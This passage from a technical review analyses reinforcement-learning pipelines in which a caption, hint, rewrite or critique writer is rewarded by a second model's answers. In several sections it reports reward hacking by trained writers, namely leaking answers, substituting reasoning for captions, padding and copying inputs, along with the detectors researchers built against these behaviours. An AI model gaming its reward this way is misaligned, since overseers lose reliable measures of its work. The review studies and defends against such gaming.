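This may understate what the two-model reward can do, because GRPO had already produced some of the available gains. When Gou and colleagues applied VPO without GRPO, the average rose from 47.5 to 51.1, slightly more than with GRPO from the same starting point. After GRPO, VPO added the most on WeMath (4.3 points) and DynaMath (4.0), two other visual mathematics benchmarks, and the least on MathVision (0.5), whose competition problems depend more on reasoning.

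Longer training doesn't seem to explain the gain. The GRPO-only writer is the best checkpoint from its run, at 300 steps, while the full system had 200 steps of GRPO and 150 of VPO. However, Gou and colleagues chose the checkpoints by their scores on the same seven benchmarks, which makes all the trained systems look somewhat better than they are. The one-point gain from the caption penalty is small enough that much of it could be luck, and the gain falls to 0.5 points with the smaller writer.

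VPO slightly weakened the writer's own problem solving. Answering alone, the 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 45.9 to 44.7. Another 100 steps of GRPO raised it to 46.0 but did not change the full system's score of 53.1. With the 3-billion-parameter writer, the same extra training raised the full system's score from 47.9 to 49.2. Gou and colleagues think VPO damaged the smaller model's tentative solutions.

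Since the check lets some solutions through, higher scores alone don't prove that the captions got better. A small human evaluation suggests they did. Four annotators compared captions that the 3-billion-parameter model wrote for 100 questions with and without VPO. They preferred the VPO caption for 62% of the questions and the other caption for 6%, and rated the rest as ties. OpenAI's GPT-4o, told to ignore any solution steps, agreed with the human judgments 87% of the time.

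### How strong the answerer should be

A stronger answerer might provide a better reward because it makes fewer mistakes. Gou and colleagues trained writers with three answerers, then tested every writer with Qwen3-8B.

| Answerer during VPO | 3B writer | 7B writer |
|---|---|---|
| No VPO | 46.1 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (weak) | 47.5 | 51.9 |
| R1-Distilled-7B (middle) | 47.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-8B (strong) | 47.1 | 51.3 |

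Of the three answerers, the one of middle strength gave the best results with both writers. The strongest gave the worst, even though the test used that same model.

Gou and colleagues first attributed this to caption length. A strong answerer can succeed with a brief caption, so the writer is rewarded for omitting details. Captions averaged 153 tokens with Qwen3-8B as the answerer and 654 with the weaker R1-Distilled-7B. The weaker model encouraged overlong captions, some of which included wrong solutions.

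They then tested whether length was the cause. They trained with Qwen3-8B again and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for each token between a caption's length and a 650-token target, so a 150-token caption lost 0.15. Captions grew to 627 tokens on average, but the system still scored 51.1. Gou and colleagues conclude that the writer had merely padded its captions, and that the answerer's reasoning ability accounts for the difference.

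The length explanation is still open because the numbers that would refute it are unreliable. The scores with and without the length term are identical on every benchmark, although the text reports a minor improvement. Both runs' scores also match those of the stricter solution check.

Another possible explanation is that GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results, and a middling answerer should produce more of them than one that usually succeeds or usually fails. Comparing the share of mixed groups under each answerer would be an easy test, but Gou and colleagues don't report those shares.

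### New answerers and the cost of training

The transfer results make it unlikely that a writer trained with one answerer learns phrasing that only that answerer uses well. Gou and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter writer with R1-Distilled-7B only, then paired it with three Qwen3 models. It averaged 51.0 with the 4-billion-parameter version, 53.2 with the 8-billion one and 53.6 with the 14-billion one. A 32-billion-parameter writer reached 57.4 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The advantage over writers without VPO held steady or grew as the answerers got stronger, so developers can upgrade the answerer without retraining the writer.

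Adapting the answerer to the writer barely helped. When Gou and colleagues trained the answerer, Qwen3-8B, on captions from the trained writer, the reward fluctuated without a clear trend and the average rose from 53.2 to 53.3.

For the 7-billion-parameter writer, GRPO took 192 GPU-hours and VPO took 260, or about $107 and $146 at a rental price of $0.56 per GPU-hour. A VPO step used 1.7 GPU-hours compared with just under 1 for a GRPO step, although VPO sampled only half as many texts per question. Most of the difference presumably comes from running the answerer. Two vision-language models that other developers built around Qwen3-8B scored higher, at 58.6 and 60.3, but used roughly a thousand times the training compute.

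### Models that read their own descriptions

RAPID's writer never gives the final answer in the full system. Other designs have one model describe the image, reason and answer in a single response, and add a reward for the description. Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, developed such a reward after finding that GRPO on easy visual questions led to short, uninformative reasoning that failed on harder ones. Their total reward is

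R = r_a + r_f + 0.1 · r_c,

where r_a is 1 for a correct final answer, r_f is 1 for the required format (caption, reasoning, answer), and r_c is 1 if a reader can answer the question from the caption alone. The reader is the language part of the model in training, without the image. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, describe it as an external text-only model, but the *Visionary-R1* paper is clear that it is not. Because training updates all of the model's weights, the reader changes too, and this is not a two-model pipeline with a fixed answerer.

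The caption reward improved scores, but simply requiring a caption appears to have improved them more. After training on ChartQA, plain GRPO scored 59.0 on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics. Requiring a caption raised the score to 62.6, and the full method reached 64.6. On MMStar, a general visual benchmark, the corresponding scores after training on everyday photographs were 54.2, 60.4 and 62.9.

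Part of the last gain may come from gradually reducing the penalty that GRPO usually applies when a model drifts too far from the starting model. When Xia and colleagues kept this penalty constant throughout training, their full method scored at most 60.9 on MathVista. With a weak constant penalty, the model wrote a short chain of reasoning in place of the caption and left the reasoning section empty. As a defense, the reader is prompted to return "Hacking Sample" instead of an answer if the caption contains answers, explanations or words such as "therefore", so the caption earns no reward.

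*Vision-SR1* also has the model read its own description. After the normal response, the same model receives the question and the description without the image, and the description is rewarded if the model answers correctly. Li and colleagues calculate separate advantages for this reward and the one for the final answer, because adding the two would make it harder to tell whether a poor score came from the description or the reasoning. The second reading increased training time from about 10.5 to 13 hours in their example, but it needs no additional GPUs for a second model. The reward includes no check for leaked answers, so a description that states the answer can receive the full reward.

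The method raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 47.1 to 48.8 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 50.7 to 52.2 for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with answer-only training on the same data. To check whether the descriptions had improved, Li and colleagues measured how often the model answered correctly but wrote a description from which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could not get the answer. They report that this rate fell from 10.4% to 9.4% for the smaller model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the larger. But the plain average of the seven rates they list for the larger model is 8.7% both with and without the description reward, so there is little sign that its descriptions became more complete.

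*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed reader but still lets the trained model answer for itself. The trained model alternates between passages that record what is in the image and passages of reasoning. A separate text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, tries to answer from the recorded evidence. If it succeeds where the trained model failed, the fault probably lies in the reasoning, so the training program softens the penalty on the evidence passages by changing their advantage from A to A + α|A|. With α = 0.5, for example, an advantage of −0.8 becomes −0.4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reader sometimes fails on good evidence, and the evidence is then blamed for the reader's mistake.

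### Training the observer and solver together

*Seeing with You* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to play two roles with different prompts. As the observer, the model sees the image and the question and writes a caption. As the solver, it uses the caption to answer the question. The solver's weights change during training, so it is not a fixed answerer.

For each question, the observer writes four captions, and the solver answers the question eight times from each. A caption's reward is the share of its eight answers that are correct, or zero if a separate model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, finds that the caption reveals the answer. This penalty is much harsher than RAPID's deduction of 0.1. Using eight answers per caption also makes the reward less noisy than RAPID's, which uses one, but it requires 32 solver answers per question.

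For the first 40 of 200 steps, the solver does not see the image. If it had the image from the start, it would tend to answer from that and ignore the caption. All four captions would then earn similar rewards, and the observer would have little to learn from. Miao and colleagues found that the spread of caption rewards shrank rapidly without the caption-only start. RAPID had much the same problem with tentative solutions. After step 40, the solver also gets the image, because captions can lose spatial and geometric details that some questions need.

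The table shows averages over eight benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO, and Miao and colleagues use several of its features in their method.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 42.45 |
| Single-model GRPO | 45.46 |
| Single-model DAPO | 47.41 |
| Observer updates only | 44.52 |
| Solver updates only | 48.19 |
| Both, solver has the image from the start | 47.16 |
| Both, solver never has the image | 47.74 |
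| Both, a fixed model scores the captions | 48.22 |
| Both, no leakage check | 48.68 |
| Full method | 49.63 |

Training the solver matters more than training the observer, but the observer's updates still add 1.4 points to the full method. They add almost nothing when a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores the captions (48.22, compared with 48.19 for solver updates alone). Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model that reads the captions should improve along with the observer, so that the observer can adapt its captions to that model's needs.

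The result doesn't show that fixed answerers are generally a bad idea. The fixed model in this test was an untrained vision-language model that reasons poorly, whereas RAPID used a dedicated reasoning model and gained 2.7 points. The two systems also differ in use. RAPID's captions go to text-only models that depend on them, while Miao and colleagues' solver can look at the image when a caption is inadequate.

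Miao and colleagues also tested the finished *Vision-SR1* model on their benchmarks, where it scored 44.93, slightly below their own GRPO baseline. The advantage that Li and colleagues found over answer-only training did not appear in this setting, but the two models were trained on different data, so this isn't a clean comparison of the methods.

Miao and colleagues tested how well the solver's success tracks caption quality by having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rate 800 captions, four for each of 200 questions. When two captions of the same image differed in quality, the reward ranked them the same way as GPT-5.5 73.5% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

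## Hints and rewritten questions for a solver

A captioner can help an answerer because it sees an image that the answerer doesn't. When the problem is plain text, both models could start from the same question, so a hint or a rewritten question has to help in another way, such as by stating the problem more clearly, suggesting an approach or carrying out some of the steps. Carrying out enough of the steps gives away the answer, and the systems below differ mostly in how many they allow.

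*AdviSD* (2026) traces the idea of training a small model to guide a large one back to Directional Stimulus Prompting, a 2023 method that trained a model to write a hint for each input and rewarded it based on the larger model's output. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a small advisor that writes advice for a black-box model's prompt. Developers can train such an advisor with a small answerer and then use it with a much stronger one.

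### Rewriting a question for fixed answerers

ReQueR, the query refiner of Zhou and colleagues, applies this to mathematics problems. The writer, Qwen3-4B, reasons about how to rephrase a problem and then writes a new version. The answerer receives only that version. The answerers are three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with their long reasoning mode switched off. Zhou and colleagues first trained the writer to imitate 6,144 rewrites from DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with GRPO on 2,048 problems, with eight rewrites per problem. The imitation stage made little difference. In one set of tests, the average score was 65.01 with the original questions, 67.72 with a writer trained without imitation and 68.01 with the full method.

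Some rewrites only remove distractions. For example, the writer removed the salesman from a problem about an electronics salesman's theory of television prices but kept the numbers. Other rewrites also complete part of the solution. The writer turned a question about the sum of the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200 into a request to add the arithmetic series from 102 to 198 in steps of 3, so the answerer no longer has to find the first and last terms.

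A rewriter can also learn to copy its input. *SAGE* (2025) reports that models trained to rewrite search queries quickly did this, because a good search engine already did well with the original query. It addressed this with a fixed penalty for exact copies. *CLPO* (2025), which trains a single model to rewrite problems for itself, instead rewards only the improvement over the original question. Doing this in ReQueR would have no effect, because subtracting the same score from all eight rewards leaves their advantages unchanged.

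### Moving problems between answerers

Each training problem has its own current answerer, initially the middle one. After the answerer has tried all eight rewrites, the program updates the assignment:

- If all eight attempts fail, the problem moves to the next stronger answerer.
- If all eight succeed, it moves to the next weaker one.
- If the results are mixed, it stays where it is.

The new assignment applies the next time the problem comes up, and training goes through the problem set six times.

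The rule is meant to avoid unanimous groups. Suppose that, with typical rewrites of one problem, the weakest answerer succeeds 2% of the time, the middle one 30% and the strongest 90%. A group of eight then has a 15%, 94% or 57% chance, respectively, of containing both successes and failures. Always using the weakest model would waste most of the groups for this problem, while the rule should usually keep the problem with the middle one. In RAPID, a mid-strength answerer also gave the best training results, but Gou and colleagues had to choose one answerer for the whole data set.

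The rule doesn't work for every problem. If even the strongest answerer always fails, the problem stays with that answerer and contributes nothing. If one answerer always fails and the next always succeeds, the problem moves back and forth between them without ever producing a mixed group. During training, more of the problems moved to the weaker answerers, as one would expect if the rewrites were getting better.

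### A leak penalty based on perplexity

A rewrite that contains the answer would earn the full reward, so Zhou and colleagues subtract a penalty when the rewrite makes the reference answer suddenly easy to predict. They measure this with *perplexity*, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. If the reference answer y* has L tokens and a judge model gives it probability P(y* | q) after reading question q, then

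PPL(y* | q) = P(y* | q)^(−1/L).

A perplexity of 10 means that the judge's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens at each step. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when the judge assigns a probability of 1 to every token in the answer. Here the judge only supplies probabilities and doesn't grade the rewrite, so it needs a single pass through the network and generates no text.

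With x for the original problem and x′ for the rewrite, the reward is

R = 1[answer correct] − 1[PPL(y* | x) / PPL(y* | x′) > 5].

The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator. In this made-up example, the reference answer is 84, which the judge processes as two tokens.

| Text before the answer | Probability of "8" | Probability of "4" after it | Perplexity | Ratio to original |
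|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10 | |
| Clearer rewrite | 0.10 | 0.40 | 5 | 2 |
| Rewrite that leaks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 8 |

The clearer rewrite halves the perplexity and is not penalized. The leaking rewrite exceeds the threshold, so it earns 0 if the answerer is right and −1 if the answerer is wrong. This is far stricter than RAPID's deduction of 0.1, because in ReQueR a detected leak can never earn more than a failed rewrite that doesn't leak.

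The ratio catches leaks that a search for the answer string would miss. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the answer is 7, and its perplexity was 35.81 given the original problem. The perplexity fell to 2.05 when a rewrite gave the answer as 2³ − 1 (a ratio of 17.5) and to 1.10 when a rewrite spelled out "seven" (a ratio of 32.6).

They chose the threshold by testing the check on a mix of legitimate rewrites and rewrites with the answer inserted. At a threshold of 5 the check found about 87% of the leaks, and at 10 it found only about half. The exact value seems to matter little for training, since writers trained with thresholds of 2, 3, 5 and 7 averaged 67.20, 66.70, 67.55 and 67.00 in later tests.

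The penalty misses even blatant leaks when the answer's perplexity after the original problem is already below 5. Perplexity is never below 1, so the ratio can't exceed that original value. Zhou and colleagues present part of this as an advantage, because a harmless rephrasing of a question like "What is 1+1?", where the original perplexity is 1.26, can't trigger the penalty by mistake. But a judge that gives four answer letters about equal probability has a perplexity of about 4, so the same penalty would probably be useless for multiple-choice questions like those in CapRL.

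### Results with the original and new answerers

When Zhou and colleagues trained without the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly, then declined later in the run. They attribute this pattern to leaked answers. Their explanation is plausible because the writer goes through the same 2,048 problems six times and can learn to solve or remember many of them. On a new problem, it would pass along its own guess, and a wrong guess can mislead an answerer that would otherwise have succeeded.

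The table shows the ablation on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school word problems. Of the three models, the writer was trained only with Qwen3-0.6B. One of the others is from Meta's Llama family, and the other is from an older Qwen generation.

| Questions given to the answerer | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.28 | 67.24 | 81.75 |
| Rewritten, imitation stage only | 50.42 | 68.46 | 82.81 |
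| Rewritten, full method | 61.57 | 71.76 | 85.43 |
| Rewritten, no leak penalty | 59.42 | 70.05 | 83.82 |
| Rewritten, no answerer switching | 54.85 | 68.32 | 82.95 |

Removing the penalty lowers the score by about two points. Zhou and colleagues warn that a leaking writer fails catastrophically with new answerers, but in these figures Llama still scores 2.8 points higher on its rewritten questions than on the originals, and the larger Qwen model scores 2.1 points higher.

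Removing the switching rule lowers scores more, by 2.5 to 6.7 points, but the rule looks less important in a separate experiment. Zhou and colleagues trained three writers with one answerer each and tested them on three benchmarks with three large models that none of the writers had trained with. The averages were 69.99, 69.66 and 69.89, compared with 70.79 for the writer trained with switching and 67.12 for the original questions. Most of the benefit for large models therefore came from training with any answerer at all, even one with 0.6 billion parameters.

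Across seven benchmarks, the rewrites raised the average score of each of nine models, by between 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 7.2 for Qwen3-0.6B. Among the seven models that were not used in training, the largest gain was 5.5 points. The rewrites also shortened answers by 5% to 17% in the cases measured.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the writer unlocks reasoning ability that the answerers already have. A simpler explanation for some of the models is that part of the gain may come from the writer's own mathematical ability, passed on in steps too small for the penalty to catch. They trained the writer from Qwen3-4B, which is better at these problems than many of the models the writer helps. Given the same rewrites, Qwen3-4B averaged 68.83 on five benchmarks, ahead of Llama-3.1-70B at 65.55. The gains for Qwen3-8B (1.7 points) and Qwen2.5-72B (3.2 points) are better evidence for the method,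 since both models outscored Qwen3-4B in that comparison.

Repeating each question gave part of ReQueR's improvement when Qwen3-1.7B was the answerer. The model's average over six benchmarks was 45.43 with the original questions, 47.11 when it was given each question twice, and 49.38 with ReQueR.

*Rewrite What Matters* (2026) applies the same method to questions in several languages. The writer's reward depends only on a fixed model's accuracy, and the safeguard against the writer solving the problem itself is an instruction in the prompt.

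### RLAD: training the hint writer and the solver

A hint adds to the original question without changing it, so the writer doesn't risk losing a condition of the problem. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) train both a model that writes hints and a solver that uses them. The difficulties they ran into also apply to pipelines where the solver's weights are fixed.

The hints, called abstractions, describe a technique or a fact and often illustrate it with different numbers from those in the problem. One problem is about sets of divisors of 2025 whose least common multiple is 2025. The hint is to represent each divisor by the exponents of its prime factors, and it includes an example with a number whose only prime factors are 2 and 5. The solver still has to apply this to 2025 and do the counting.

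The hint writer's reward is the solver's average success rate with the hint. Qu and colleagues identify three ways in which this can go wrong:

1. The hint writer learns to solve the problem itself and passes on the solution, which earns a high reward.
2. The solver is too weak or too strong for the problem, so every hint earns the same reward.
3. The solver learns to ignore hints, however good they are.

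A fixed answerer may ignore hints from the start, but a solver in training can easily learn to ignore them, because getting better at solving problems without hints raises its reward just as well. Qu and colleagues therefore mix in problems without hints and give every solution to them a reward of zero, right or wrong. On those problems, only the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model still affects training. The solver can raise its reward only on problems that come with a hint, which should encourage it to use the hint.

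To keep out solutions disguised as hints, they had a model make 16 attempts at an answer using the hint without the problem, and accepted the hint only if every attempt failed. They applied this test to hints that OpenAI's o4-mini had written by summarizing solution attempts, and used such hints to start off the hint writer. During training, they instead relied on an instruction not to reveal the solution and on a language model that checked the hint for the answer. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related test, in which small classifiers try to pick the right option using only the hint and the options.

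The hint-only test is good at catching hints that state the answer, such as "the answer is 468". It can't catch a hint that gives a complete method and leaves the solver only to put in the problem's numbers, because the test withholds the problem. Qu and colleagues sorted hints from before and after training into categories and found that step-by-step procedures requiring no further insight had become more common. These may be excellent hints, but they also move work from the solver to the hint writer.

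The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025, a US high-school competition. All three rows use Qwen3-1.7B as the solver, and "with hints" is the average over four hints per problem.

| Solver | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.75 | 36.25 |
| After single-model DAPO | 37.92 | 34.90 |
| After RLAD | 38.04 | 42.45 |

Without hints, RLAD's solver is no better than the one from single-model training with DAPO. Hints raise its score by 4.4 points but lower the DAPO solver's score, so it seems that a solver has to learn to use hints. RLAD's lead over DAPO on AIME 2025 is 4.5 points, or between one and two of the test's 30 problems. Its leads on two other sets of mathematics problems are smaller, at 3.2 and 1.9 points.

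The zero-reward rule accounts for little of this gain. In an ablation, adding the rule raised accuracy with hints from 36.51 to 37.50. A training schedule that starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones then raised it to 42.45. If the DAPO run did not use the same schedule, the comparison overstates RLAD's advantage.

When Qu and colleagues gave the hints to o4-mini, a solver they had not trained, its accuracy rose from 80.38% to 85.83%. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gain, because the hint writer is a much weaker model and would rarely solve a problem that o4-mini gets wrong. New mathematical knowledge is also unlikely to be the main cause, because the hint writer was first trained on o4-mini's own hints. The hints more likely steer o4-mini away from an approach it would otherwise have tried first and stuck with.

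### HiLL: hints that the solver must later do without

HiLL, the method in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses hints during training to help a solver with problems on which all eight of its attempts fail. The solver is then tested without hints. Here too, both models are trained.

For each such problem, the hint writer reads the question, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and produces four hints. The solver makes eight new attempts with each. A hint that gives away the final answer or a key intermediate result gets a fixed reward of −0.2. Any other hint h for question q gets

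R(q, h) = [1 − p̂⁸ − (1 − p̂)⁸] · exp(−max(ρ̂, 0) / 0.3),

where p̂ is the share of the eight attempts that succeed. The first factor is the chance of a mixed group at that success rate. It is zero if all attempts fail or all succeed, 0.66 for one success in eight and 0.99 for four.

The second factor uses *hint reliance*, ρ. For a correct solution that the solver wrote with the hint, ρ is the logarithm of the ratio of the solution's probability with the hint to its probability without it. Reliance is low if the hint only suggests factoring, which the solver might have tried anyway. It is high if the hint supplies the factors and the solution starts from them, because the solver would be unlikely to write that solution without the hint.

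Xia, Xu and colleagues prove a link between reliance and success on the bare problem. Let p be the solver's chance of success without the hint, p_h its chance with the hint, and ρ_c the average reliance of its correct hinted solutions. Then

ρ_c = log(p_h / p) + D,

where D measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions. D is never negative, so p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ_c). With made-up values of 0.4 for p_h and 1 for ρ_c, the solver must already succeed without the hint at least 15% of the time.

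Despite its name, this transfer bound describes the solver as it is now and doesn't predict what the solver will learn. It also implies that reliance must be high on hard problems. If a hint raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 40%, ρ_c is at least log 400, or about 6, and the second factor would be practically zero. The training program avoids this by dividing reliance by the length of the solution. Over 600 tokens, a reliance of 6 becomes 0.01 per token, and the factor is 0.97. This makes the reward usable, but the proven bound no longer applies to it.

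So the evidence for the second factor has to come from the experiments. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks, without hints at test time.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| Single-model GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| HiLL without the reliance factor | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

The reliance factor adds 0.9 and 1.5 points. HiLL also beats GRPO on two benchmarks outside mathematics, by 2.2 and 3.6 points. Both methods ran for 500 steps, but each HiLL step takes 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step with the Llama model and 2.6 times as long with Qwen. A GRPO run with the same compute would be a fairer baseline.

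With the reliance factor, hints became shorter and contained fewer formulas. Xia, Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the hint writer had learned to give concepts instead of calculations, and they give two hints as examples. One suggests introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, which fits the description. The other fits less well because it includes an estimate of the result. It is for a problem about finding the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10, and describes the result as "just above 25".

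The answer to this problem is 25. The angle A between the sides of length 33 and 14 has cos A = (14² + 12² − 10²) / (2 · 14 · 12) = 5/7, and the square of the diagonal is 33² + 14² − 2 · 33 · 14 · 5/7 = 625. The hint was chosen to show restraint, but it almost gives away the answer and is slightly wrong. It isn't clear how common such hints are. This one apparently passed the leak check, and the reliance factor offers little protection against it, because a solver can write an ordinary-looking solution and let the number 25 influence only a few tokens. Only about one attempt in eight succeeded with this hint.

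*Teach to Learn* (2026) trains a single model both to write hints and to solve problems. Average accuracy was 48.07 with ready-made hints from Qwen3-8B and 48.80 with those from the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. It reached 50.16 with hints the model wrote for itself during training, even when it was not trained to write them. How well a hint writer fits the current solver may matter more than the hint writer's size.

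### Many ideas for one hard problem

Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, return to a fixed answerer and use hints to make its attempts more varied. When a model attempts a hard problem 128 times, many of the attempts take much the same approach. Their writer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lists up to ten different ideas in one response. The 128 attempts by the answerer, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, are divided among these ideas, and each prompt contains the problem and one idea. Labiad and colleagues call the trained writer a search policy because its ideas direct the answerer's search for a solution.

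The reward goes to the whole list of ideas and can be computed in two ways. The first gives 1 if any of the 128 attempts is right. The second gives the success rate of the best idea on the list. Suppose the best idea on one list leads to one correct answer in 13 attempts, and the best idea on another leads to six. Both lists get 1 under the first rule, but they get 0.08 and 0.46 under the second. GRPO learns from differences in reward, so the second rule gives it more signal, and training with that rule produced the better idea-writing model.

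They trained on problems that the answerer solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and tested on 1,000 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. The table shows the share of test problems solved at least once in 128 new attempts, and the accuracy of a single attempt.

| Source of ideas | Solved in 128 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.23 |
| Ten generic tips | 22.6 | 0.32 |
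| Untrained 7B writer | 28.9 | 0.77 |
| Untrained 32B writer | 33.8 | 0.82 |
| Trained 7B writer, any success | 35.3 | 1.48 |
| Trained 7B writer, best idea's success rate | 39.2 | 2.18 |

The answerer solves 19% of the problems without help, because it can fail a problem 128 times and still solve it on a later attempt. Ideas from the best writer double that share, and half of the improvement comes from training the writer. The content of the ideas matters. When Labiad and colleagues gave each problem the ideas meant for another, the share fell to 23.9%, close to the result for generic tips. The trained writer also helped Llama-3.3-70B, a model it had never been paired with, raising its share from 26.2% to 34.3%. Llama's share was 28.9% when it wrote its own ideas.

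Even with the best writer, about 98% of individual attempts fail, so the method is useful mainly when there is a way to check answers. When Labiad and colleagues trained the 7B model to answer the problems itself, it solved only 24.7% of them within 128 attempts but was right 16.3% of the time on a single attempt. For a user who wants one answer and can't check it, the directly trained small model would be much better.

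Training also takes a lot of compute. For each problem, the writer produces eight lists and the 32B model makes 128 attempts per list, for a total of 1,024 answers. The same model then compares each answer with the reference answer. Generating and checking the answers takes up about 94% of the training time. Once the writer is trained, producing a list takes less than a quarter as much compute as one attempt by the answerer.

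The reward doesn't penalize leaks, so Labiad and colleagues afterwards used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to check whether each idea stated the reference answer or an equivalent value. It flagged 0.44% of the ideas, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged idea. Since the trained writer raised the share of solved problems by 20 percentage points, leaked final answers can account for only a small part of the gain.

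It is less clear why the writer leaked so little. The directly trained 7B model learned to answer about one in six of these problems on the first try. A writer with that skill would probably earn a higher reward by putting its answer on the list. The prompt tells the writer not to solve the problem, and 200 training steps may have been too few to override that instruction.

The audit also checks only for the final answer. One test problem defines a sequence of functions by repeated integration, starting from x², and asks for their sum. Before training, the writer suggested looking for a pattern in the integrals. After training, it worked out the first two, x³/3 and x⁴/12, and proposed a general form. The audit would pass this idea, even though the writer has done the first steps of the solution.

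## Critiques that a fixed model uses to revise its answer

A hint reaches the answerer before it has tried the problem, while a critique comes after a first attempt. The writer then has a concrete text to examine, but it can also do a new kind of harm, because a bad critique can lead the answerer to abandon a right answer. One round has four steps:

1. The answerer drafts a solution.
2. The writer reads the question and the draft, and writes a critique.
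3. The answerer reads the critique and revises its draft.
4. A program checks the revision against the reference answer or runs it through tests.

### The four cases

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct revision and 0 for an incorrect one. If 80% of the drafts are already correct, a critic model that always responds "looks good" earns 0.8 on average without helping. The reward should therefore depend on the change from draft to revision, for example by being the revision's score minus the draft's.

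The table has one critique for each of the four cases. The middle columns give the GRPO advantages if all four critiques form one group. The last column gives the advantages if the two critiques of the wrong draft form one group and the two of the right draft form another.

| Draft → revision | Final score | Change | Advantage from final score, one group | Advantage from change, one group | Advantage from either, grouped by draft |
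|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1.41 | +1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | −1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

When critiques of different drafts share a single group, the final score reinforces approving a correct draft as strongly as repairing a wrong one. Grouping critiques by draft solves this without changing the reward. As in ReQueR, subtracting the same score from every reward in a group has no effect.

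*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter when a group does mix drafts. Unlike the pipelines here, it trains the model that revises and uses stock criticism, such as a request to check the answer. With a 9-billion-parameter model and a reward for the final answer, the average gain from revising was 0.2 percentage points. Scoring the four cases separately raised the gain to 4.2 points, and tuning the scores (1 for a repair, 0.6 for a preserved answer, −1 for a spoiled one and −0.1 for a persistent error) raised it to 5.1.

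### RL4F: a small critic for GPT-3

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) used an early form of the loop. T5-large, with 770 million parameters, wrote the critiques, and OpenAI's GPT-3, more than 200 times as large and treated as a black box, wrote and revised the answers. T5-large first learned to imitate ready-made critiques, then was trained by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization.

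For two of the three tasks, everyday plans and story summaries, the reward was the word overlap between GPT-3's revision and a reference text. The third task, putting 3 to 12 words in alphabetical order, has a proper check. Its reward was

R = 1 − d / max(n, n*),

where d is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the revised list from the sorted one, and n and n* are the lengths of the two lists. A perfectly sorted list earns 1.

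| Critiques for the sorting task | Lists sorted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None (first drafts) | 63.7 |
| The fixed sentence "Improve the answer." | 65.9 |
| Writer after imitation only | 38.9 |
| Writer after reinforcement learning | 66.1 |
| Correct critiques | 75.9 |

The critique model first learned by imitation from artificially scrambled lists, whose errors differ from GPT-3's own, and the resulting critiques made GPT-3's answers much worse. Reinforcement learning reversed this decline, but the trained model's critiques beat a fixed sentence used as the critique by only 0.2 points, or two lists in a test set of 1,000. The trained model did better on plans, where word overlap was 22.1 with its critiques and 15.8 with the fixed sentence, though human critiques reached 40.7.

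The fixed sentence is an important baseline because a second attempt can succeed regardless of the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) raises this objection to rewards based only on the final response. Its method, which trains both models, rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the other model follows it, and that aspect of the response improves. When all the critiques in a group concern the same draft, successes that don't depend on the critique favor none of them on average, so these successes mostly add noise.

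### CTRL: critiques tested by running code

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to programming, where unit tests provide an exact check. In its method, CTRL, both models start as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and training changes only the one that writes critiques. Each critique has an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The training set contains 18,820 problems.

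Before training, the model is a poor critic of its own code. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, it solves 7.88% without critiques and 8.36% after revising with its own critiques. If it sees test results while writing the critique, it solves 11.76%. If the answerer gets the raw test results instead of a critique, it solves 8.97%, so most of the benefit comes from interpreting the results.

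The supervised stage uses this ability to produce training examples:

1. A sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) tests the draft, and a program turns the result into a note. If every test passes, the note recommends brief praise. If every test fails, it recommends a fresh start. For a partial failure it gives the input, the expected output and the actual output, and for a crash it gives the code and the error message.
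2. The model writes a critique with the note in view.
3. Xie and colleagues discard critiques that mention the note, then train the writer to produce the remaining ones without it.

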